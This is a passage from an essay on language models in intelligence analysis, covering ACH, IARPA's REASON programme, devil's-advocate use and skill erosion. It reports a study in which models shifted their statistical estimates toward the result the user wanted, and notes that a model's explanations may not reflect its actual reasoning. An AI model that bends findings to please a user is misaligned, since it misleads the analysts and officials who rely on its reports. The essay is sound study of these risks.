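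Critics also object to the assumptions behind such techniques. Chang and Tetlock argued in 2016 that a technique meant to correct one bias can push analysts into the opposite one. If ACH persuades an analyst who is rightly 90% sure of a judgement to say 60%, the analyst's expected Brier score worsens by 0.09. In 2018 Chang and colleagues warned that structured techniques can make analysts less consistent. The tribe experiment supports this warning. Only one of the 25 analysts who used ACH applied its scoring rule in the same way to every fact, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose consistency the researchers could judge.

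Another weakness is that ACH treats each row as separate evidence. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, point out that ACH discourages analysts from considering how items of evidence depend on one another. For example, almost everything the US agencies had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Ten reports from him would have filled ten rows of a matrix and been treated as ten separate pieces of evidence.

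One reply from defenders of ACH is that few of the analysts in the tribe experiment used it properly. The technique requires analysts to count only the evidence against a hypothesis, and just five of the 25 did so. On this view, the experiment shows what happens when analysts use ACH after half a day's training, but provides little evidence of how well the method could work when experts use it. But most analysts who use ACH will have had similar training, and the rule that most participants ignored is questionable because it discards half of the information.

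Defenders can also object that the task was artificial because it supplied all the hypotheses and exact figures, whereas real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves and work from vague or dishonest sources. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method which does not help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. That is convincing for weighing evidence but less so for thinking of further hypotheses, which ACH also asks analysts to do, because the scenario already named all four tribes. As for dishonest sources, Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, repeated the test with evidence of varying reliability, and ACH still gave no advantage.

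The remaining defence of ACH is that it makes reasoning visible. Heuer argued that it helps colleagues see where they differ and discuss it without making the dispute personal. This is plausible, but Dhami and colleagues found little research on it, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a colleague who read the matrix would have been misled about why they reached that conclusion.

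These findings give reasons both for and against having a model run ACH. Software can apply a scoring rule in the same way to every item, which people find difficult, and this consistency may help. In the tribe experiment, four of the five analysts who scored consistently chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who did not, although five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. But ACH ignores base rates, so a model that follows it perfectly will ignore them too. Using a model would remove the effort that kept analysts from using ACH, but it is still unclear whether the method is worth using.

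### Tools that run the techniques

Early demonstrations with language models produced usable first drafts with some revealing mistakes. In *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave GPT-4 the eight steps of ACH and asked whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The model produced three hypotheses: Russia would use nuclear weapons, would fight only a conventional war, or would use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. It favoured the third. Coulthart and colleagues likened the result to an entry-level analyst's first draft. The hypotheses had a basic flaw because ACH needs them to exclude one another, and a state can fight a conventional war while making nuclear threats.

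They also had GPT-4 play devil's advocate against the Iran section of a published US threat assessment. A devil's advocate is supposed to argue that the judgement is wrong, but the comments they describe mostly asked for more detail, such as a clearer timeline for a possible nuclear weapon. For red teaming, the model played an invented extremist cornered by police at a public event. Its first answer was shallow, and its answers became more specific only after they made the prompt more specific.

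Roberts's tool for checking key assumptions had a different problem. When he gave it a report on North Korean IT workers who take jobs abroad under false identities, its list of assumptions included that the workers use false identities and that they take part in cybercrime, which are claims the report sets out to show. A useful check would have identified what the authors took for granted, for instance that the accounts they traced belonged to North Koreans. An analyst who saw a long list labelled as assumptions might well believe that the check had been done.

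*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested models on intelligence exercises that required connecting facts across many documents. The models were good at grouping documents and writing reports but poor at in-depth reasoning, and one model linked two people because their names were similar. Current models are far more capable, so these mistakes may no longer occur.

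Developers can also divide the work among several copies of a model, often called agents. One proposes hypotheses, another searches for evidence, a third fills in the matrix, and a fourth critiques the result. This makes it easy to apply several techniques to the same question, and an agent that has not seen the first draft may be less likely to defend it. But copies of one model have the same training, and if they all use the same withdrawn report, their agreement adds no evidence. A human red team has the same weakness if its members all trained together, though they may have read different things.

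The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes instead that software collect and sort material while analysts record each judgement as structured data, such as how reliable a source is and how much weight it deserves. The record cannot be changed, so someone can later score it against events. Its authors are building an intelligence service of this kind. The paper leaves the judgements to analysts because a model's explanation of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. If that is right, a matrix filled in by a model is weaker evidence of how the model reached its conclusion than it appears to be. The paper says that the system does not in itself make analysts more accurate, but makes their accuracy easier to measure.

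### IARPA's REASON programme

The most ambitious attempt to build such a tool for analysts is Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON), led by Rieber. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, presented it in January 2023 as a successor to CREATE, its programme from 2016 to find better ways to structure arguments. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes one of the systems funded under CREATE.

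An analyst using REASON would write a draft, press a button and receive comments on it. IARPA's *REASON*, the programme's web page, compares this to a grammar checker that looks at evidence and reasoning instead of language. The call for proposals, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON) Program* (2023), requires the software to find relevant evidence that the draft leaves out, including evidence against its conclusion, and to identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. The software must turn both into comments that help the analyst improve the report. The call notes that existing techniques take so much time that they are "not widely used", and suggests that the software might apply some of them automatically.

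In an example Rieber gave DefenseScoop, the software points to a report that the analyst had overlooked and that contradicts the draft, and the analyst lowers the stated confidence. In the border case, the software might find the agent's report about blood supplies after the analyst had drafted a warning of invasion.

Because the analyst writes a draft before the model comments on it, the analyst cannot anchor on the model's answer, and comparing the original and revised drafts shows which comments the analyst accepted. The main danger is that the model will omit contrary evidence, which may lead the analyst to conclude that none exists.

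IARPA described how it planned to test the systems in its answers to bidders' questions. Each round would have about 25 problems for each of the three parts, on political, military, economic and other topics. The systems would search at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major news outlets and could return up to eight pieces of evidence per problem, in order. Separate tests would use classified material. Each phase would end with a final exam that people took individually, which would allow a comparison of analysts with and without the tool.

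Bidders also asked how a system should tell real strengths in a draft from apparent ones. IARPA answered that being well written or persuasive is different from being well reasoned. That distinction is right, but applying it may be the hardest part of the programme, because the human ratings used to train models can reward persuasiveness as well as sound reasoning.

One way to test whether a language model can spot faulty reasoning is to damage good reports on purpose. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) does this with reports by security teams that monitor computer networks. It keeps the observed facts but removes the explanation of how they lead to the conclusion, or replaces words such as "because" with vaguer ones. The damaged report still sounds conclusive. The researchers then check by hand whether a model's comments identify the faults that a reviewer should raise. The same procedure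 would work for intelligence reports, although a missing explanation is probably easier to spot than a complete but wrong one.

We do not yet know whether REASON works. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) described an investment of nearly four years with "no guarantee of success", and the programme's web page lists no results. Proposals were due in May 2023 and the two phases were to last 42 months together, so the programme could not have ended before November 2026. The lack of published results therefore does not mean that it has failed.

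Analysts are getting tools that draft for them before anyone has published a test of tools that would check their drafts. Rieber told DefenseScoop that software able to write whole reports would have to be "just about perfect" and was a long way off, but within three years the CIA had used AI to generate a whole report.

### A model as opponent

Language models are attractive as devil's advocates because they don't face the social consequences that colleagues can face for arguing against a popular view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested a model in this role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). They gave groups of people advice from an AI system and added a language model that argued either against that advice or against the majority of the group. They found some evidence that groups relied on the advice more appropriately when the model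 challenged the advice itself. The participants were not intelligence analysts, and the AI system gave a simple recommendation that a group could accept or reject.

An opponent is useful only if the people listening know that it would have argued the other side just as readily. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) provides evidence on how readily models do this. It uses invented data on prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. In the data, mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three. The average rise was about 4% by the end of the period, and a competent but simple analysis of the whole period would find about 2%.

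Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some requests asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. Others said the user wanted to show that they do, or that they do not. The data and the question were otherwise the same. They ran each request 15 or 30 times per model, then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 answers in all.

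To measure how far a model gave way, they compared its average estimates under the neutral request and under the request to show no rise:

Compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model finds a 2% rise when asked neutrally and a 0.5% rise when the user wants no rise, its compliance is (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A model that gives the same answer in both cases scores 0.

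The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often changed their results most to suit the user. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all produced much smaller effect estimates when the user wanted to show no rise. Newer models tended to be both more accurate and more compliant, and the shop data showed the same pattern. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same abilities may explain both. A model that can analyse data in many defensible ways has more ways to reach the answer its user wants, and a model that interprets context well can better infer what that answer is.

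The finding has several limitations. Compliance is a ratio, so it is unstable for models that find almost no effect to begin with, and comparisons with weak models are uncertain. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. Each request started a new conversation, so the study did not test whether a model that had reached the right answer would abandon it during an argument. Statistical analysis of prices also differs greatly from judging a foreign leader's intentions, which leaves more room for interpretation and has no known answer to compare with.

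Allen and Peterson argue that a model can present results sympathetically without changing them. They are replying to the objection that the models were only following instructions, since a user who asks for help in showing something has asked for one side of the case. I find it hard to see how an analyst could rely on a tool that changed the results.

The wording of the request therefore matters for structured techniques. Devil's advocacy needs a model that will argue for whatever conclusion it is given, but the same behaviour would distort an ACH matrix. An analyst who asks a model to argue that an invasion will not happen should expect a good case regardless of what the troops are doing, and should judge it by the evidence it cites. For a matrix, the analyst should start a fresh conversation and not mention the draft or its conclusion.

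Allen and Peterson recommend putting the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. In the border case, an analyst could ask the model why the troops are there, then ask it to argue that they will invade, and then that they will not. If the scores for the agent's report change with the request, the model is responding to the analyst's wishes, and the analyst should score that row by hand. Stable scores are a better sign, but a model that has misread the report about blood supplies may misread it in the same way all three times.

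## Language models as training partners, and what happens to skill

A model that helps an analyst write a better report today may leave that analyst no better at writing the next one alone. An assistant is only as good as the work people do with it, whereas a training partner is only as good as the work they do once it has gone. Measuring either requires a comparison group that never had the model:

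Assistance effect = score with the model − comparison group's score on the same task

Training effect = later score without the model − comparison group's later score

A model's assistance effect and its training effect can have opposite signs. If new analysts score 90 on practice problems with a model and 60 on a final test without it, while colleagues who never had it score 70 and 65, the assistance effect is +20 and the training effect is −5. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that psychologists have long separated performance from learning. Records of how people use AI at work capture performance far more readily than learning. The Pentagon now requires a count of how many staff use a model, but that count would not show a negative training effect.

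### Four proposed roles

In 2023 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an early paper on language models and intelligence analysis, co-written by GCHQ's chief data scientist. The paper did not propose using the models to train analysts. techUK's *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (2024) covers the same subject and lists five uses: office tasks such as proofreading, writing software, drafting early versions of reports, searching large collections for knowledge, and analysing text. It compares a model that drafts reports to "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and heavy revision. Later proposals, most of which give little detail, describe four roles for the model in training.

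**Critic of a draft.** The analyst writes an assessment, the model lists its weak points, and the analyst revises it. IARPA's REASON would provide this kind of criticism to assist analysts. For the exercise to count as training, the analyst must then write a second assessment alone, so that an instructor can see whether the same faults return. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) proposes a "Chief Skeptic" that would challenge national security staff instead of complying with them. Todd Bacastow, who works on geospatial intelligence (the analysis of maps and satellite images) at Penn State University, recommends reversing the roles. In *The Possible Cost of GEOINT Analysts Using LLMs* (2026), he suggests exercises in which learners criticise, revise and challenge what a model has written.

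A model used as a **Socratic questioner** withholds its answer and asks questions. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British company that applies psychology to public policy, published a complete set of instructions for such a model in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The instructions tell the model to act as a "Reflective Guide", reply with open-ended questions and name common decision-making traps. It might ask what the user is assuming, how the problem would look from the opposite side, or which small part to tackle first. An analyst who thinks fuel deliveries point to a missile test would have to say what else could explain them, and what a state that only wanted to look ready for a test would do differently.

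A model can play a source or policymaker, so that the trainee questions an invented agent or briefs an invented minister. An instructor could tell the model that the agent heard the test date from a cousin and will admit this only if asked directly, then see whether the trainee asks. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) suggests using models in wargames and for personalised learning, though for military personnel in general. In Wavell Room's *AI Spy*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London called the Turing Institute's list far too conservative. He argued that models can offer insight into how other people think, and cited a study in which GPT-4 did well at recognising false beliefs.

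A model may play a foreign general convincingly but inaccurately. Bacastow warns that models can encourage "mirror imaging", the assumption that adversaries think as we do, and a trainee who practises with such a character may just learn the model's assumptions. Practising briefings carries less of this risk, because a model playing a minister can expose a muddled explanation without resembling any real minister.

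A language model can generate practice cases by writing a file of reports on an invented crisis or by disguising an old one. The trainee gives probabilities, which the instructor can score at once. This would help with the slow feedback that makes analysts' judgement so hard to improve. For example, a trainee might be right only 60% of the time when claiming to be 80% sure. Over ten cases, this overconfidence is hard to distinguish from bad luck, because the trainee would be expected to get six right, and a well-calibrated analyst would get six or fewer about 12% of the time. Over 50 cases, the trainee would be expected to get 30 right, and a well-calibrated analyst would get 30 or fewer only about once in a thousand attempts. A trainee could get through 50 short cases in a few weeks.

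The difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer. In an invented crisis, the right answer is whatever ending was written for it, so a trainee can do well by learning what kind of ending the model tends to write. Real cases avoid this problem, but trainees may recognise them even when the details are disguised. Instructors would probably need a mixture of both, and would have to check that the evidence in each file supports the probability estimate they reward.

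techUK's article raises a problem that affects every one of these roles. Users who know less than the tool may accept its false statements, and trainees usually do know less. An instructor can check a set of practice cases once and use it for years, but cannot check every live conversation between a trainee and a simulated agent. For this reason practice cases look like the safest place to start.

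### The precedent: games that reduce bias

IARPA had already tried to train analysts' judgement through its Sirius programme, which began in 2011 and funded video games that taught players to recognise and resist cognitive biases. Morewedge and colleagues tested such games in two experiments published in 2015. Players made judgements that tended to bring out a bias, then received an explanation of the bias, feedback on how biased their answers had been, and further practice. Other participants watched an instructional video on the same biases.

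The first experiment covered the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances, the belief that one is less biased than others, and confirmation bias. The second covered anchoring and two other biases. Playing a game once reduced people's bias scores by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% at least two months later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both points.

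These are large effects for a single session, and they lasted. But the participants were not working analysts, and the test questions were designed to reveal the same biases that the games covered. A lower bias score does not show that someone will forecast more accurately, since people who have learned to distrust their first hypothesis may also abandon it when it is right. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge partly addressed this in 2019. They gave graduate students one of the training games and looked at how they handled a business case, without telling them it was a test. Trained students were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their initial hypothesis. But the study used only one case, and the students were not analysts either.

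The Sirius games had fixed answers and gave each player feedback on their mistakes, but a conversation with a language model may have neither.

### Learning with a model at hand

In the best-known experiment on learning with a language model, published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics with their usual materials, with an unrestricted version of GPT-4, or with a tutoring version. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but not the full answer. During practice, students with the unrestricted model scored 48% higher than those without a model, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In an exam without any help, students who had used the unrestricted model scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a model,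 while those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe the tutor as having "partially mitigated" the harm. A more sobering result for anyone training analysts is that practice scores more than doubled with the tutor, but exam scores did not improve. Withholding answers may also not account for the whole difference between the tutor and the unrestricted model, because the tutor had the correct solutions, while the unrestricted model had to work them out and sometimes got them wrong.

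Working adults show a similar pattern. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, and asked them to learn it. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. According to InfoQ (2026), the group with GPT-4o averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on finding errors.

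That gap matters because finding errors is the skill people need to supervise a model. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, describes the analyst's role as shifting towards spotting the machine's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and resolved them on their own. The group with AI saved little time because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. All of them finished, though, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

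From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the model:

| How they used the model | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
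| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. This is weak evidence that analysts can keep learning if they ask a model for explanations, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or better programmers to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so someone who scored badly might still learn the library well over a month of using it.

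A trainer who wants analysts to practise without a model may struggle to stop them using one. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested how well 55 students remembered programs they had written, 29 of them with ChatGPT and 26 without. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group and 85% of the others could accurately recall a line of their own code. Two days later the figures were 45% and 65%, and 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. One likely reason is that the students without ChatGPT spent longer on the work, averaging 11.4 minutes on the third task compared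 with 5.9 for the ChatGPT group. An analyst who has to explain to a minister why a report calls a missile test "likely" may find that difficult two days after a model wrote the sentence, although the explanation doesn't require remembering the sentence word for word.

*AI Cosmos* (2026), also on programming, is the closest experiment to scenario training. It randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary assistant, a model acting as a teacher, or a scenario in which they could write, run and correct their own code. Neither the teacher nor the scenario version would give a complete solution. The scenario group learned most, among both weaker and stronger students, which suggests that working on a task helps more than explanation alone. But every group had a model, so the experiment cannot show whether any group learned more than it would have from a book or a human teacher.

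### Does better judgement carry over?

These experiments concern technical skills. BIT tested whether people who have made decisions with a model decide better afterwards without one, which is closer to an analyst's work. It recruited about 3,800 British and American adults online and gave them scenarios designed to provoke well-known biases. One group had no model, one could consult Google's Gemini if they wished, one received its help more directly, and one had to interact with the Reflective Guide. BIT then removed the model and gave everyone two new scenarios.

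One new scenario tested the sunk cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it. Participants read that a film they planned to see had terrible reviews, and some also read that they had already bought a non-refundable ticket. The other scenario tested the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look more attractive. It offered gym memberships, with or without a decoy. BIT found no significant difference between the groups in the size of either effect.

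The decoy result is not very informative, because people had little to learn from the earlier decoy scenario, about magazine subscriptions. Those without a model had not shown the usual effect, and the model's advice was muddled. The sunk cost result is more informative, because the model had reduced that bias in the group that received its help directly, while it was present. But people seem not to have applied the lesson to a decision about a cinema ticket a few minutes later.

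This fits what made the Sirius games effective. BIT's participants received advice on one sunk cost problem, but nobody scored their answers or gave them a second problem to practise on. The Reflective Guide did no better, so asking people good questions once does not seem to be enough either. There was also no sign in the experiment that a few minutes with a model made people's later decisions worse.

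Heavy drop-out weakens both conclusions. BIT reports that 94% of participants without a model finished the survey, compared with only 65% of those with the Reflective Guide. Those who stayed were younger and less likely to have a job than those who left. If the people who gave up had the least patience for careful thought, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The drop-out rate is also a warning for anyone planning Socratic training, although employees on a course cannot leave as easily as online volunteers.

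### People who already have the skill

Deskilling means losing an ability by leaving the task to a machine, so it can only happen to people who already had the ability. Liu and colleagues came close to testing for it in three experiments on American adults, using fractions and reading comprehension, which most adults learned at school. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the model without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

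| Experiment | People analysed | Correct afterwards, with earlier AI | Correct afterwards, never had AI | Skipped, with earlier AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Part of the large gap in the first experiment is an artefact of how participants were excluded. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the model could reach three by copying its answers. The final sample was missing 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the comparison group had lost many of its weakest members. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before anyone could use the model, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points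 to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

In that second experiment, 61% of participants given the model reported using it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems without the model, compared with 76% for those who had asked it for hints and 89% for the few who had not used it. All three groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but that test had only three easy problems, so it was a crude measure of ability. Liu and colleagues say that this part of the analysis does not establish cause.

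The results of the experiments may also reflect missed practice rather than lost skill. The comparison group had just solved a dozen similar problems and was warmed up, while many of the others had spent ten minutes copying. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The test came immediately afterwards, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect would have vanished by the next morning or grown with months of use.

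Their finding on persistence may still be the most relevant one for analysts. They suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone starts to feel slow. Much of an analyst's value comes from persisting with dull work, such as opening the fortieth report on a missile site because the first 39 did not settle the question. If a model makes that persistence feel unreasonable, analysts could give up sooner and do worse work, even if they keep all their knowledge.

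The main evidence from experienced professionals comes from doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI.

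A fall of six percentage points among experts is alarming, and it resembles the errors of omission described earlier. However, the study was observational. Patients were not randomly assigned to an examination with or without AI, so those examined without it may have been healthier than the patients of a few months earlier, or the doctors may have been busier. The tool also recognises images rather than writing text. If the decline is real, it suggests that a few months of routine use can weaken attention even in people with long experience.

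Evidence from office work is thinner. Surveys link frequent use of AI to weaker critical thinking, but Shen and Tamkin point out that such studies cannot show which causes the other. They also cite work by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who could do data science with AI but not once they lost access to it. The consultants had neither gained nor lost lasting skill, and Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton.

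None of these experiments trained intelligence analysts. The nearest case is a military planning exercise described in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*, in which students used a model that the company Scale AI had adapted with their teachers' help. Scale AI also taught the students how to question the model. One lesson from the exercise was that falsification, or trying to prove an idea wrong, remained a job for people. The article does not compare what these students learned with what others learned without the model.

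### How junior analysts learn

A new analyst who drafts an assessment of a missile programme usually gets it back with many comments. A senior colleague may ask why the draft says "likely" when only one agent has reported a test date, and send the analyst back to the file. The analyst then finds that the agent has been wrong twice before. After a few dozen such exchanges, the analyst starts to check an agent's record without being told.

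If a model writes a junior analyst's first draft, a senior colleague's comments correct the model's reasoning instead of the analyst's. The junior may pass the comments back to the model, which fixes the sentence in seconds. The senior colleague cannot easily tell from a clean draft what the junior has understood, and may stop asking. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argues that AI can reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which junior analysts learn to think analytically and develop sound judgement. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Dangers of Overreliance on Generative AI in the CT Fight* gives a similar warning about intellectual growth in counterterrorism.

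Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, explain how this can happen without anyone intending it. Juniors learned by doing routine work, so organisations never had to choose between getting that work done and training their staff. Once a model can do the work in minutes, training becomes a separate cost that someone has to justify. Their example is a student whose AI-assisted vaccination plan is logical and well supported but would fail, because it overlooks unreliable refrigeration, power cuts and public mistrust. They argue that people learn to notice such things through repeated contact with uncertainty and its consequences.

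This is a plausible account of how expertise forms, but it includes no measurements. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* states that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Controlled experiments can detect such erosion but are small and short, while data on workplace use cover millions of people without measuring what they have learned.

The old apprenticeship may also have been less effective than its defenders claim. Junior analysts learned from seniors who had the same slow feedback and whose forecasts nobody had scored. Mentors also pass on house style along with judgement. An analyst who worked through 200 scored practice cases might be better calibrated than one who spent two years having drafts corrected, although nobody has run that comparison.

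### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills are no longer worth the effort of learning. Bacastow recalls that teachers in the 1980s feared spell checkers would make students lazy and careless, and few people now miss the lost practice. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) builds an economic model of a version of this argument. In the model, basic literacy in a skill keeps its value because workers need it to direct and oversee AI, and advanced expertise keeps its value too. At the levels between them, AI replaces people directly and further training earns them little. The paper assumes this pattern to explore its consequences, and does not derive it from data.

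If the pattern holds for intelligence work, agencies could stop teaching juniors to summarise cables and concentrate on the expert judgement they still need, but people usually have to learn intermediate skills before expert ones. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but students need to learn before algebra. Summarising cables may be similar, if it teaches juniors a foreign ministry's usual language and so helps them notice when it changes.

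An agency could ask of each task whether people need the skill it uses to check the model's work, whether they would need that skill if the model were unavailable or compromised, and whether it leads to a skill they need later. Formatting references meets none of these criteria, so a model can do it, while weighing an agent's reliability meets all three. Drafting is harder to classify. People can probably do without practice in choosing words, but they still need to be able to decide what the evidence supports, and many do that by writing.

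Bacastow's proposals would protect that part of the work. He suggests that learners produce difficult assessments without a model, explain aloud why they agree or disagree with its output, and work with both a human mentor and a model, taking on more responsibility as their expertise grows. He wrote the article with ChatGPT's help and says he felt comfortable doing so because of his decades in the field. New recruits lack that experience, which is a good reason to give them stricter rules than their seniors, even if the seniors find those rules hard to defend.

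A trial could test such rules by randomly assigning recruits to draft with or without a model for their first year, then having all of them assess the same cases alone. A common rule of thumb is that the number of recruits needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect, measured in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, about 0.74, would require around 30 recruits per group, which a large service could manage. Detecting an effect of about 0.2, the size of the gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, would require 400 per group. Few services are likely to hire that many analysts in a year, and if they pooled several years' recruits, the last intake would be using quite different models from the first.

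## Whether people judge better with a model's help

In the experiments closest to analysts' work, people mostly do better and finish sooner with a language model than without one. But they often do worse than the model does alone. These results are a good reason to give analysts language models, but they don't show how analysts should use them.

"Better" covers speed, accuracy, calibration and writing quality. A model can improve one and harm another, and few trials measured all four. All the trials used models that developers have since replaced.

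### Finding answers in documents

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, ran the trial that comes closest to intelligence analysis. They randomly assigned 30 German soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security to work with or without the AI functions of a tool called deepCOM. Technical problems ruled out one soldier, leaving 14 with AI and 15 without. The soldiers averaged 27 years old and were not expert analysts.

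Each soldier had to brief a commander on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017, using 50 news articles. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said ordinary bombs had hit an insurgent gas store. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful, but all 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The AI group could type a whole question and get an answer with references, read automatic summaries, and see names and places highlighted. The others had the same screen with a keyword search. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer questions in note form, with a source for each answer, and then five minutes to rate how likely various claims were.

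Nitzl and colleagues marked the answers against those of seven experienced military analysts, who worked without the AI functions or a time limit and took nearly four hours on average. The AI group scored higher overall, and its probability ratings were closer to the experts'. Its advantage was clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as a number or the name of a group, and was not significant on questions that called for a longer argument.

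Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool mainly helps with direct, factual questions. They may be right, but with groups of 14 and 15, their study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit on the other questions. Two of the three sets of argumentative questions also came late in the session, when both groups were running out of time.

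Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If the AI found a relevant fact that all seven experts had missed, a soldier who reported it would have received no credit. Ratings closer to the experts' do not show better calibration either, because nobody scored the ratings against known outcomes. The groups with and without AI both had 30 minutes, so the trial did not measure speed. Nitzl and colleagues infer that AI can save time by comparing the AI group's 30 minutes with the experts' four hours.

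deepCOM got two trick questions wrong because it always found a passage that seemed to fit, even though the right answer to both was "none". The first was which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack. The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. An analyst who asks which units have left a border could likewise get a list of units when none has left.

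*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* describes the core of analysts' work as "sensemaking", which includes forming hypotheses, choosing between rival interpretations and bringing out dissent. No public trial since then seems to have tested practising intelligence analysts on this work, though agencies may have run trials in secret.

Central banks have tested professionals on documents, with similar results. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) asked three financial analysts at the US Federal Reserve about the public disclosures of nine European banks, which ran to thousands of pages each. For some questions, the analysts searched the documents by hand. For others, they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, linked to a search tool, once and had to accept its answer. Two weeks to three months later, they returned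 to the questions they had put to the model and could prompt it again or open the documents. A separate research team had already agreed on answers after several rounds of review.

| Method | Agreement with the reviewed answers | Reported time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search by hand | 52.9% | 4.0 min |
| Accept the model's first answer | 58.9% | 0.3 min |
| Use the model, with follow-up allowed | 65.9% | 1.2 min |

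The figure of 0.3 minutes must be a mistake, because the shortest recorded time was 0.5 minutes. The three analysts each averaged between 0.5 and 0.7 minutes, so accepting the first answer was roughly six to eight times as fast as searching by hand.

Botti and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy in exchange for speed, but found none. Agreement rose most on simple questions, from 67% by hand to 90% with follow-up allowed. On complex questions it rose only from 35% to 41%. Some of the benefit of follow-up may have come from seeing the same questions a second time.

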